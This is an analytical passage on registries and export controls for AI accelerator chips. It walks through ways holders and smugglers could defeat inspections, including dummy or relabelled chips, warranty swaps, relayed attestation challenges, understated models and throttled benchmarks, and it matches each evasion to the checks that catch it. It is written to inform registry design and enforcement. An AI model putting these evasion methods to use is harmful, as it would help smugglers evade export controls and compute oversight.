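A holder that no longer has a registered chip can fill the entry with one of four things: a dummy, a cheaper part that works, a genuine part that is dead or stripped, or a software record with no hardware. The table shows how each would fare in the registry's four operations. It applies where the holder enters the chip, because a manufacturer that registers its own output would be entering real chips.

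| Behind the entry | Entry by the holder | Transfer | Inspection | Retirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dummy | Survives if the registry accepts a typed serial number | Survives if the buyer is in on it | Survives a count or a label check, fails when someone switches it on | Survives if a written report is enough |
| Cheaper working part | The same | Survives with a complicit or careless buyer | Also survives a start-up on the holder's own computer | Survives unless someone looks under the heat sink |
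| Dead or stripped genuine part | The same | An honest buyer refuses it, except as a repair project | Fails to start, but the holder has a believable excuse | A dead chip may survive a close look |
| Software record only | Survives if the holder can register online | Survives on paper | Survives a remote inventory, fails any visit | Survives only if nobody asks for the remains |

Dummies are easiest to pass off in a warehouse, where nobody expects a machine to be running. A registry could give stored chips a separate status with a time limit, after which the holder must install them or let someone open the boxes. Honest distributors would object, because they routinely hold boxed stock and their customers want the seals intact. A limit of a few months would probably spare most of them, and would still have caught servers that were supposedly in storage from the spring of 2025 to December.

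A cheap working part costs more than a non-working one, but it can run in a live data centre. It draws power, gives off heat and answers on the network, so it would satisfy an inspector who asks to see the machines running. The holder can also edit what the management software displays. None of the documented fake RTX 4090s worked, and the Justice Department does not allege that working substitutes were used in the Supermicro-linked case. Filling 17,000 entries there with working cards at even $1,000 each would have cost $17 million, excluding servers. That is about 3 percent of the $510 million, so cost alone would not have ruled it out.

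Genuine parts that no longer work are the hardest to reject by eye, because the marking and the die are authentic. A dead H100 may be unable to report its unique number, and its label can come from another card, so an inspector could confirm that it is an H100 but not that it is the one in the registry entry. A stripped board is easier to catch, since it passes inspection only while its cooler stays on.

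The supply of dead chips limits this method. One of the Shenzhen workshops that repair smuggled accelerators handles up to 500 a month. Even if it handed over all of them unrepaired, it would need almost three years to supply the 17,000 that the August count would have required. Dead chips could cover small gaps in a registry or slow, steady diversion, but not a scheme of that size.

A fake software record costs almost nothing and has no such limit. It can go unnoticed wherever the registry relies on the holder's own reports, so periodic certification, one of the four mechanisms in the 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, needs an independent check. The holder would use the serial numbers of real chips it no longer has, since invented ones are easy to catch. Attestation would stop most of this, because a database record has no key to sign with. But the real chip still has its key, and if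 its new owner cooperates, the old holder could forward the registry's challenge to the chip and send back a valid signature. Forwarding the challenge would delay the answer, and pinging measures that delay.

### Two devices with one number

Duplicate detection lets a registry catch some false entries using only its own records. The manufacturer issues each serial number once, so if two devices are registered under the same number at the same time, at least one entry is false. The same is true if a number is recorded in two places too far apart for one device to have travelled between them in the time between the records.

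Checking for duplicate numbers works only if both devices come to the registry's attention. Suppose a chip in a Singapore data centre has the number 1001 and its holder reports it every week. If a trader elsewhere registers another card as 1001, the registry soon has two reports of one number. But suppose the holder of chip 1002 sells it to a buyer in China, who never connects it to anything the registry can see. The holder puts the number 1002 on a dummy and keeps reporting it, so the registry still receives one report a week from Singapore.

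| What happened | Devices with the number | Devices reported | Duplicate found? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing; the entry is true | 1 | 1 | No |
| Someone copied the number of a chip still in use | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Someone copied the number of a chip that has gone silent | 2 | 1 | No |
| Someone moved the sticker from the chip to a dummy | 1 | 1 | No |

The last two rows result from diversion. The Information's 2024 investigation described smugglers who copied serial numbers from servers already in China, which is an example of the third row. The Supermicro-linked dummies, as Singh and colleagues describe them, are an example of the fourth row. In both cases, the genuine machines were in a country where American inspectors could not read their labels.

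The check is still useful because it stops a forger from reusing a valid number. Together with the manufacturer's list, it ensures that a registry never has more live entries than the manufacturer made chips. Every false entry must then use the number of a real chip, and that chip must stay hidden. The two checks cannot establish whether the chips are at their registered locations.

A duplicate reveals a conflict but not who caused it. The first person to register a number may be the forger, particularly for accelerators that left the factory before the registry opened, and the other holder may have bought a second-hand card in good faith. Typing errors and board repairs would also produce duplicates, probably far more than fraud would in the first years. To resolve the conflict, someone has to examine both devices or have both sign a challenge. If chips have a hardware key, a copied number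 fails at once unless the forger has also extracted the key, in which case duplicate detection is one of the few checks left.

A hidden chip may come to light when a later buyer looks up its number, customs seizes the card, or the owner wants a repair. Nvidia told CRN that it provides no service or support for unlawfully diverted systems. That is a sensible penalty, but it also discourages owners from telling Nvidia the number. Refusing the repair and sending the number to the registry would be more useful. Most owners in China would know not to ask Nvidia, though, and can use local workshops instead.

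Publishing the register, as some advocates want, would help too, since second-hand buyers could see that a card offered in Hong Kong is listed as running in Malaysia. But a public list would also reveal live numbers that are worth copying. A lookup limited to one number at a time would keep most of the benefit and reveal less.

Inspections can also miss duplicates if they happen one after another. A holder with two warehouses and enough dummies for one can move the dummies, or their stickers, between visits, so that each number appears once in the inspectors' notes. Visiting both sites on the same day prevents this but requires a second team. It is cheaper for inspectors to attach a numbered seal to each unit they examine and look for it on the next visit. A hair dryer might remove the seal too, but the holder would need to put the right seal back on the right unit.

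### Repairs that close the wrong entry

A registry could go further by requiring every chip to respond periodically and treating a missed response as suspicious. A diverter would then prefer to have no entry at all. Accelerators fail and holders replace them, so a diverter could get an entry closed by reporting a repair or retirement, as ordinary holders do.

A holder who wants to sell working chip A to a forbidden buyer could put A's label on a dead chip of the same model and return it under warranty. The manufacturer scraps the dead chip and ships a new one, C. The registry closes the entry for A and opens one for C, and both changes look correct. Chip A still works but has no open entry, so nobody will come to inspect it. This deception has to work only once, whereas a dummy has to pass every later inspection, and the holder also gets a free chip. The buyer who returned a stripped RTX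 4090 under its original serial number cheated a seller in much the same way.

This method requires dead chips that have no open registry entries of their own, and a registry can limit the supply of those. If the dead chip has an open entry, using it to close A's entry leaves the other one open with no chip to account for it, and the holder gains nothing. Suitable chips could be accelerators that failed before the registry existed, factory rejects that should never have left the plant, or chips that the registry has retired but nobody destroyed. The last group is the easiest to eliminate. Thomson Broadcast's transistors, which were sent away as scrap and sold as new by the recycler, show the risk of recording parts as retired without destroying them.

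The manufacturer is best placed to notice the swap because it receives the returned card and holds the record linking each card's serial number to the number in the die. If the returned chip can still output its number, the manufacturer would see the mismatch at once. Some dead chips will not be able to, and the registry should close their entries with the chip's identity marked as unconfirmed. It should also count these marks by holder, since a holder whose failed chips are always too damaged to identify warrants an inspection.

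Failure rates provide another check. Suppose 5 percent of a model fail each year and a holder has 1,000 of them. The expected number of retirements is 50, with a typical chance variation of about 7 a year. A holder who reports 80 is above the expected number by more than four times that variation, which should prompt questions. A report of 60 would look like bad luck, although ten working chips may be gone. The number of chips a holder could hide this way grows more slowly than the fleet. With 100,000 chips, the expected number is 5,000 and the typical variation about 69, so an excess of 1 percent of the fleet, or 1,000 chips, would be obvious.

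That calculation overstates how much the registry could detect, because it assumes that every holder's chips fail at the same underlying rate. Failure rates vary with cooling, workload and age. A hot data centre that runs its chips at full load might genuinely lose twice as many as a cool one. The registry would have to compare similar sites, and in its early years it would have few to compare. The check should catch a holder who suddenly retires a large batch, but it will be much less effective against one who overstates his failures a little every year from the start.

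Honest repairs also complicate the records. When a workshop moves a working die to a new board, the card's serial number changes but the die's number stays the same. A registry that tracks only the card would retire one chip and enter another, even though the chip is the same. If the old board goes back into service with a different die, the registry would not record the change. Recording the card's number and the die's number before and after every repair would prevent both errors.

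Chips in China could also get warranty service through a registry entry that was false from the start. A diverted chip that fails could travel back to its registered holder, who would return it under its true number. It would pass every check at the manufacturer because it would be the right chip. The replacement could then go where the first chip went, and Nvidia would have unknowingly serviced a diverted system. The registry would show only an ordinary failure and a prompt replacement. The Justice Department does not allege this in the Supermicro-linked case, and shipping failed chips back across a border has its own risks.

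Failed cards that nobody retires are a less obvious problem. A data centre could keep them in storage, still listed as live, and change a few labels to pass them off as working cards it no longer has.

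## Making a controlled chip pass as an uncontrolled one

A smuggler may want anyone who checks his controlled chips to mistake them for a slower model or an ordinary computer part. This is the reverse of filling racks with dummies so that inspectors think powerful chips are still there. How much the smuggler has to disguise depends on the criteria for controlling accelerators under US law.

### How the rules measure a chip

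The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts advanced accelerators in export class 3A090 and the computers and boards that contain them in class 4A090. Its first rule, in October 2022, relied on operations per second, and exporters objected that "operation" was undefined. BIS agreed in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the term was ambiguous and replaced the measure with Total Processing Performance (TPP).

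TPP counts multiply-accumulates, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI models spend most of their computing time on these. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulates the chip can do each second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it works on. The formula multiplies by 2 because each multiply-accumulate has a multiplication and an addition. Chipmakers usually advertise speeds that already count both, so those speeds only need to be multiplied by the bit length. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest result counts.

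Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a maker could split one controlled chip into several small ones that each stay under the TPP limit. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS replaced connection speed with density as a control criterion. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links to other chips.

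| Class | A data-centre chip falls in it if |
| --- | --- |
| 3A090.a, the stricter class | TPP is at least 4,800, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | TPP is from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

These thresholds date from October 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reviews the changes BIS made in November 2026 and mentions no change to these thresholds.

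Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the server-module version of the H100. That figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips, which the rules do not count. Without them the speed is half as large, 989.5 trillion, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The press reported a speed of 148 trillion for the H20, which gives a TPP of 2,368.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Class |
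| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 (server module) | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither |
| RTX 4090 D | 294 | 4,707 | 608 | 7.7 | Neither, because Nvidia sells it for gaming |

The November 2026 rule provides a rough check on the H100 figure. It restricts data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP, which The Vanguard USA, relaying a calculation by TechCrunch, equates to about 750 H100s or H200s, or 16,000 TPP each. The card version of the H100 is slower, at about 12,100 TPP, so a registry that lists only "H100" can be wrong about a chip's TPP by a quarter.

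The H20 falls below the TPP threshold for 3A090.b by 32 and below the density threshold by about 0.3, and Nvidia plainly designed it to do so. A chip with the H20's TPP needs a die of more than 740 square millimetres to stay under a density of 3.2, so a small, efficient die would have exceeded that limit. The density limit therefore favours large dies with much of their capacity switched off, which somebody might later try to switch back on.

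Although the H20 was outside both classes, the US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that H20s bound for China needed a licence because of their memory and connection speeds. Disguising an H100 as an H20 would therefore do little to help a smuggler ship it directly to China. It would help more on an indirect route through Malaysia or Singapore, where since November 2026 a chip in 3A090 has needed a licence unless the buyer is American.

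### Where the name still counts

An H100 with an H20 label is still legally an H100, because the formula that determines whether a chip is controlled doesn't use its name. Building the chip into a larger machine doesn't change much either. In 2023 a commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exempt computers that contain a single controlled chip. BIS refused, to keep people from using such machines to get around the controls.

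Some rules do depend on how a chip is described, though. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 stays outside 3A090 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. The RTX 4090 D, a gaming card that Nvidia made for China, has a density of 7.7 and would be in the stricter class if Nvidia sold it for servers. Chinese workshops already move gaming chips onto server boards, so the original marketing is weak evidence of where such a chip ends up.

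The rules also take the speed in the formula from the maker, using the highest figure in its manual or brochure. If an owner raised an H20's clock by 2 percent, its real TPP would be about 2,415, which is over the 2,400 threshold, but its classification would still be based on Nvidia's published number.

In practice, exporters and customs officers look up a chip's product name and rely on the maker's classification rather than measuring the chip, so a chip with a false name also gets a false TPP. The monthly reports that BIS now requires for some shipments to American-owned buyers in Southeast Asia and Brazil have the same weakness. National Law Review's list of their contents includes the parties, class, product name and stock number, TPP, quantity and date, but not serial numbers. If an exporter reported H100s as H20s, the name, class and TPP would all agree.

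The remote-access limit also gives data centres a reason to understate their chips' performance. A site with 2,000 H100s has about 31.7 million TPP and would need a licence to rent all of them to Chinese customers. If its records showed H20s instead, the total would be 4.7 million, well under the limit.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The clearest case of someone hiding what an accelerator is comes from Houston, where federal prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, covers three men whose legal positions differ.

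| Defendant | Position when prosecutors announced the case | What the court papers state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | Pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025 |
| Fanyue "Tom" Gong, owner of a New York technology company | Charged with conspiracy to smuggle goods | His workers replaced Nvidia labels with those of a company that did not exist |
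| Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company | Charged with conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act | Recruited people to inspect the mislabelled GPUs and told them not to mention China |

According to the complaint against Gong, the group bought the GPUs through front buyers, who claimed that the GPUs were for customers in the United States or in countries where no export licence was needed. The GPUs went to several American warehouses, where workers replaced the Nvidia labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN" and prepared them for export. The group shipped or tried to ship the GPUs to Hong Kong and mainland China, with papers that described them as generic computer parts.

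The charges against Yuan show a drawback of the disguise. Prosecutors allege that once the GPUs carried a meaningless label, the Hong Kong logistics company handling them wanted people to inspect them on its behalf. They also allege that after federal authorities detained some of the equipment, Yuan directed discussions about a story to get it released.

In the prosecutors' announcement, the $160 million relates to Hsu's case and the relabelling to the charges against Gong. Some accounts combine the two. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), for example, describes one network that smuggled $160 million of chips by means that included rebranding. The prosecutors' announcement does not give the number of GPUs that carried the false label. It also uses "allegedly" for Hsu's false paperwork, although he had already pleaded guilty, so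 his plea may not cover every detail.

At the accelerator prices implied by what Shenzhen repair shops charge, $160 million would buy between 6,000 and 11,000 chips. Investigators seized more than $50 million worth of GPUs in the whole operation.

Hsu was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026 and faced up to ten years in prison. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), published on 1 December, reviews this case and four others. It still presents the relabelling as an allegation and does not report a sentence for Hsu or an outcome for Gong or Yuan.

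Gong's workers allegedly removed a respected name from excellent chips, whereas the workers in Shantou who remarked chips for the defence market had put one on poor parts. An officer can look up an H100, but nobody publishes specifications for a SANDKYAN card. Such a label might get past a quick look, but it should fail as soon as a registry requires every accelerator that crosses a border to carry a number from a known manufacturer, because a missing number would be reason enough to open the box.

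Prosecutors more often describe lies about the buyer or the destination. EconoTimes mentions a Tampa case in which the supposed buyer of the GPUs was Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports October 2026 charges against Greg Lui, who allegedly sent more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. His papers allegedly listed false destinations but contained nothing false about the chips.

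Lying about the destination was easier while exports to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence, because an exporter could describe the chips accurately and still ship them. The November 2026 rule removes much of this advantage. Smugglers may respond by finding American-owned front companies, which are exempt. Some may instead start to hide which model they are shipping, so the small number of such cases so far is a poor guide to the next few years.

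### Levels at which a chip can be understated

| Level | What is false | Evidence for AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customs description | The goods named in the shipping papers | Alleged in Operation Gatekeeper |
| Box or card label | The brand, model or number on the outside | Alleged in Operation Gatekeeper |
| Reported model | The name the card or its computer displays | No public case of a controlled chip under a lesser name |
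| Reduced version of a die | The limits that make the chip a lesser model no longer hold | Shown on a mining card, with no known case of anyone using it to evade controls |
| Order to the factory | The designer's account of what the chip is for | US rules already guard against it |

A false customs description does not change a chip's registry entry. If Nvidia had registered the Gatekeeper chips at manufacture, the registry would have listed them correctly, with a front buyer as the holder. The registry could have helped only if customs had checked the contents of the box against it. Otherwise the chips would have stayed registered to an American company until someone asked to see them.

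False labels matter more when holders register chips themselves, as they will with most older accelerators. Registering a smuggled or diverted H100 as a lesser model gives its holder an innocent explanation for the heat, power cables and server, whereas an unlisted accelerator in a working data centre invites questions from any inspector who notices it. A registry should therefore expect some voluntarily registered chips to be listed as lesser models.

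Altering the host computer's software is again the easiest way to change the reported model, and a holder who reports inventory remotely could use it to list every H100 as an H20. The lack of public cases is weaker evidence here than for fake gaming cards. The buyer of a fake RTX 4090 complains when it fails, but the owner of an H100 reported as an H20 has a fully working accelerator and a reason to keep quiet.

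The registry entry for a reduced version of a die, such as the H20, is accurate at manufacture and becomes false only if someone removes the limits. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, so removing the limits could restore a lot of performance if both chips use the same die design. No public report describes anyone doing this to an H20.

The nearest precedent is the unlocked CMP 170HX, a mining card that uses the same die as the A100. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, just above the 3A090.a threshold of 4,800. If the modified card's untested tensor units also run at the A100's speed, its performance would put it in 3A090.a, though its name and brochure would still describe a mining card.

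### Chips ordered under a false description

A designer can understate a chip's capabilities before it is made. A foundry such as TSMC and the company that packages its dies both rely on the customer to tell them what the finished product is. If the customer describes an AI accelerator as some other kind of chip, the factory's own records are false from the start, and no one has to alter the label or firmware. That would undermine registration at manufacture, the step a registry has most reason to trust.

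In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added a presumption that a logic chip made on an advanced production process is a data-centre chip in class 3A090.a. The presumption did not apply if the designer had approved or authorised status, or if a trusted foundry or packager attested that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion. A foundry can estimate the number of transistors from the die, so this test does not depend on the customer's honesty. A correction in the Federal Register (2025) confirms that chips under the presumption have needed a licence for every destination since 31 January 2025.

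The November 2026 rule depends less on the chip and more on who designed it. National Law Review reports that BIS removed two of the ways that designers in China, other restricted countries and the five newly controlled ones could overcome the presumption. These designers must now generally have approved or authorised status themselves. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and certain allied countries can't qualify as authorised. Israeli companies are among those excluded, and they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The change is hard on honest designers in those countries, but a foundry no longer has to decide whether a customer's description of a chip is true.

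A registry could adopt the same presumption for accelerators it can't verify. If a holder enters an unconfirmed chip as an H20, the registry could count it as an H100, the most capable product known to use the die. Owners of genuine H20s would object to entries that overstate their computing power more than sixfold. They could rebut the presumption through attestation if the manufacturer matched the chip's identity to a model. The burden would fall mostly on older chips without signing keys, which an inspector would have to check under the heat sink.

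### Testing H200s before they go to China

On the day prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Hsu had pleaded guilty two months earlier to smuggling H200s and other chips. A registry that records chips as "controlled" or "uncontrolled" would have needed a new entry for every H200, even though the chips had not changed. Recording the TPP, memory speed and connection speed avoids this problem, because officials can work out a chip's status under the rules in force at the time.

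On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of qualifying chips from the United States to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is closer to both limits, with a TPP of roughly 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second.

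The exporter must certify, among other things, that sales to China will not delay American orders and that the TPP exported will be no more than half the TPP American customers have received in the same product. It must also explain any change in the model's specifications since launch. This helps guard against understated performance, because a maker could otherwise improve a chip and keep selling it under the same name.

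Every shipment must also go through an independent laboratory, and the exporter cannot send the chips abroad without the laboratory's certificate. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale apart from its fee. It has to confirm that the chip's TPP, memory speed, connection speed and memory capacity are "at or below" the figures in the licence application.

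This is a test for chips that are more powerful than declared, and no other US rule described here requires one. It would expose an exporter who passed off a faster model, such as Nvidia's B200, as an H200. It would be weaker at catching a less capable chip. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200 and less memory, so it would be "at or below" on all four measures. The rule also requires the laboratory to confirm that the exporter's description is accurate, and a careful laboratory might reject an H100 on that basis. Export officials have little reason to care if a Chinese buyer receives a worse chip than he paid for, but a registry would then list the wrong model.

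Performance tests generally miss capacity that someone has switched off, because they measure only what the chip does during the test. This hardly matters for the H200. If it ships with 132 of its die's 144 blocks enabled, as the H100 does, enabling all of them would raise its TPP to about 17,300 at the same clock speed, still far below the ceiling. A performance test of an H20 would give much less assurance.

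The laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses itself, which is better than letting the seller choose, as L-3's Chinese supplier did. But the rule gives no sample size, and the exporter hires the laboratory, which therefore has an interest in keeping a customer. BIS's power to disqualify a laboratory at any time partly offsets that interest. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release says that the testing verifies "performance and security", but the regulation does not require the laboratory to test security.

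A passed test shows that the sampled chips were no faster than declared when an American laboratory tested them. It does not tie the result to individual chips or affect where they go afterwards. Smugglers like Hsu avoid the test entirely, because only licence applicants have to have their chips tested. The companies that apply are mostly large manufacturers with a lot to lose, and nobody has accused one of shipping a faster chip under a slower chip's name.

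The laboratories could still be useful to a registry because of the scale of the sales approved for Chinese buyers. Those sales include H200s and MI325Xs, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. If a laboratory recorded the number in each die it tested alongside the measured speeds, the registry's entries would rest on better evidence than the maker's word. The rule does not require laboratories to record the die numbers.

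## Which checks catch which fakes

The laboratory test for H200s bound for China would cost too much to run on every accelerator in a registry, so inspectors will mostly rely on cheaper checks. Roughly from cheapest to most expensive, an inspector can read the paperwork, read the label, query the computer's software for the model and serial number, request attestation, run a benchmark or send the part to a laboratory. A more expensive check isn't always more effective. For example, a benchmark can't expose an H100 that its holder has slowed down and registered as an H20, but attestation, which is cheaper, can if Nvidia helps.

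### Paperwork, labels and software

An official can check a shipment's invoices, shipping records and leases against the registry from a desk in minutes. A match establishes only that the documents agree, so it is reliable only if the people who wrote them were honest. In the Supermicro-linked case, one defendant allegedly helped to produce false leases for the manufacturer's compliance staff. Paperwork is more useful when the official can get records of the same transaction from two parties who don't know what the other has recorded. Comparing Chinese and Malaysian trade figures revealed a $3.2 billion gap in server shipments without anyone opening a box, though it could not show which servers were missing.

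Reading a label takes about a minute if the inspector can reach it. In a server with eight accelerators he often can't, because the modules sit under large heat sinks inside a heavy case, and he will be tempted to read the number on the outside instead. The check shows that an object carries a number the registry expects, but it is reliable only if the label has stayed on the same part since the factory. Comparing numbers with the manufacturer's list catches invented ones, and searching for duplicates catches some copied ones.

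There seems to be no published error rate for label checks on accelerators. American chipmakers said they quickly settled 85 percent of queries when checking customs photographs, but that figure doesn't measure how many they settled correctly. More discouragingly, GAO ordered parts under invented part numbers from four vendors, and all four supplied something.

Querying the software is the easiest way to check every GPU. One command returns the model, serial number and unique number of every GPU in a server within seconds, and a script can repeat it across a data centre overnight. The results are reliable only if the management tool, the driver and the vBIOS are. An inspector can avoid relying on the holder's tool and driver by starting the server from his own drive, which might take a quarter of an hour per machine and interrupts whoever is renting it. He then has to trust only the vBIOS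 and the server's own firmware.

These checks work better together. If the inspector compares the number on the card's label with the stored number that the software reports, and then asks the manufacturer whether that card left the factory with that die, a forger has to get the label, the stored number and the die right instead of just one of them. A dead card can still get through, because it can't report anything and its owner can say it's broken.

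### What attestation proves

Attestation replaces trust in the host computer with trust in a key inside the chip. The inspector, or a service acting for him, sends the GPU a random number. The GPU puts that number in a report with measurements of its firmware, which are short codes that change if the firmware changes, and signs the report with its key. The verifier then checks four things:

- a certificate issued under Nvidia's authority vouches for the key;
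- Nvidia has not revoked that certificate;
- the random number is the one the verifier sent, so the report is not a recording;
- the measurements match the reference values that Nvidia publishes for that version of the firmware.

The check takes seconds once the software is in place. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier learns from it, including the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver and vBIOS versions, and whether debugging is switched on. The list omits location, owner, speed, memory size and the number of working processing units. A successful result therefore shows that a genuine Nvidia chip with a particular identity signed a fresh report while running firmware that Nvidia recognises.

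The hardware model may not identify the product, because Nvidia defines it only as "GPU Hardware Model" without specifying whether it means the product or the die. If it means the die, an H100 and an H20 could return the same value, assuming they share a die design. The vBIOS version would separate them, but it identifies the firmware, not the silicon. Because the verifier picks reference values by firmware version, a card running another model's genuine firmware might match them. Nobody has publicly shown this on a chip with attestation keys. A registry can avoid the problem by asking Nvidia which model it sold under the chip's unique identifier.

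A signed report also doesn't show that the chip being inspected produced it, since the holder may have forwarded the random number to a chip elsewhere. An inspector on site can prevent this by cutting the network before he sends the number, unless the holder has hidden another connection. NVIDIA's guide to its attestation tool describes an option to check evidence from a saved file, so he could collect the signed reports while offline and verify them later.

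Verification depends on Nvidia even when someone else appears to do it. Intel's attestation service forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia's and returns an error if Nvidia's service is unavailable. An international registry would have to accept that an American company could change the reference values or revoke a certificate, and that its service could go offline. Tee and Happel warn that somebody could extract a chip's key. Nvidia could then revoke the chip's certificate, but only after learning of the theft.

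The larger limitation is that older accelerators lack the keys, which can't be added later. The H100 and H200, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, do have keys, and the sample output in Nvidia's guide comes from a Hopper chip. But Nvidia's installation instructions support attestation for confidential computing, the feature that shields data from the machine's owner, only inside a protected virtual machine running one of two versions of the Ubuntu operating system. An inspector at a data centre that doesn't use the feature may have to ask the holder to reconfigure the servers. No field trial appears to have measured how often attestation wrongly accepts or rejects a chip.

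### Benchmarks work in one direction

A benchmark measures what a chip can do, whatever its claimed identity. Suppose an inspector uses an accelerator to multiply two matrices, each with 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns. This takes 2 × 100,000³, or 2 × 10¹⁵, operations. At its advertised speed of 989.5 trillion operations a second, an H100 needs about 2 seconds, while an H20 at 148 trillion needs about 13.5. Real chips fall short of their advertised speeds, so the inspector should time a known genuine card first. With 16-bit numbers, the two matrices and their product occupy 60 gigabytes, which fits in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

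A dishonest host could return rubbish after 2 seconds, so the inspector has to check the answer as well as the clock. Doing the multiplication again would take another H100. A method known as Freivalds' algorithm avoids this:

1. The inspector makes up a random column of zeros and ones.
2. He multiplies the second grid by the column, and then the first grid by the result.
3. He multiplies the chip's answer by the original column and compares the two results, allowing for rounding.

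This check takes about 33,000 times fewer operations than the original task. A wrong answer passes one trial with a probability of at most a half, so twenty trials reduce that chance to less than one in a million. The inspector must choose new grids each time, or the holder could store the answers in advance.

The holder could also share the work among several lesser cards. Seven H20s are together slightly faster than one H100, if they can exchange data fast enough. Testing every card on the site at once makes this much harder, because no idle cards can help. It also takes the whole site out of service, which is a bigger burden than the few seconds of arithmetic.

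Heat, power caps and other running jobs can slow a genuine card, so the pass mark on a speed test has to be below the card's full speed. An H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's speed and would fail any sensible test. The card version of the H100 has about 76 percent of the speed of the server module, and a test strict enough to separate them might fail some overheated modules. An H100 and an H200 calculate equally fast, so only a memory test separates them.

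The asymmetry follows if the test itself is secure. Let R be the speed of the model listed in the registry, C the chip's real top speed and M the speed the inspector measures.

1. A chip can't run faster than its top speed, so M is never greater than C.
2. If M reaches R, then C is at least R, and the chip can do what its entry promises.
3. An overstated part has a C below R. Its M will also be below R, whatever the holder does, so it fails.
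4. An understated part has a C above R. Its holder can run it below full speed until M equals R.
5. The inspector then gets the same result that an honest chip of the registered model would give.

A benchmark can show that a chip has at least a certain level of performance, but it can't rule out that the chip is capable of more. A holder who wants to pass off an H20 as an H100 needs performance that the H20 doesn't have, whereas disguising an H100 as an H20 only requires limiting its performance during the test. Longer or repeated tests don't help, because the holder can limit the chip every time.

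The argument applies to each measure separately, so a memory test can sometimes catch a chip whose speed is understated. According to press reports, the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the standard H100. Registering an H100 as an H20 therefore understates its speed but overstates its memory, and a test that fills 96 gigabytes would expose the fake. An H200 registered as an H20 would pass that test because it has more memory than either chip.

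Monitoring chips in normal use can also measure what they are really doing, since a holder who hides H100s presumably wants to run them at full speed. If a site uses much more electricity than its registered chips could account for, either the register is wrong or the site has other equipment. That is a reason to inspect, but it won't identify any individual chip.

The inspector needs evidence from the silicon to show that a chip is understated. If the declared and actual models use different dies, looking at the die is enough. If they share one, he needs the chip's unique identifier and the manufacturer's record of how it left the factory. That record is out of date if somebody has since unlocked the chip, as Kate did with her mining cards. Nvidia would then have to read the fuses and compare them with those it burned, and none of its published attestation results covers this comparison.

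### In the laboratory

Laboratory tests examine the chip itself rather than the data it reports. Technicians first use microscopes and solvents to look for sanding, recoating or a second marking. They then X-ray the part to see its internal structure without damaging it. Finally, they open a sample and compare the die with a genuine one. The full process takes days and requires specialised equipment, and opening the package destroys the part. Based on Shenzhen repair shops' prices, each accelerator destroyed costs roughly $14,000 to $28,000.

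Most of the parts in the Senate's investigation had a plastic case that a forger could sand and repaint. On a large GPU, removing the heat sink exposes the bare back of the die, and the marking is on the silicon itself, so a microscope is more useful than solvent. Because the circuits face downwards, the laboratory has to image them through the silicon with infrared light or grind the silicon away. An X-ray takes less work and can show whether the memory stacks and solder joints are where they should be. It would also expose a plastic die immediately.

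Two standards from SAE International, an engineering standards body, cover most of this work in aerospace and defence. AS5553, first published in 2009, is for companies that buy parts, and covers choosing suppliers, inspecting deliveries and reporting fakes. AS6171, from 2016, is for laboratories. It describes test methods and calls for more tests on riskier parts. A registry could likewise check chips that holders entered themselves more closely than those registered at manufacture. It should be careful about adopting the rest of either standard, because both were designed for buyers who want to know whether their parts are genuine.

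No good figure exists for how many counterfeits laboratories miss. The closest is ERAI's count of suspect counterfeits that had passed electrical tests, but it covers only parts that somebody eventually caught, so it cannot include fakes that passed every check.

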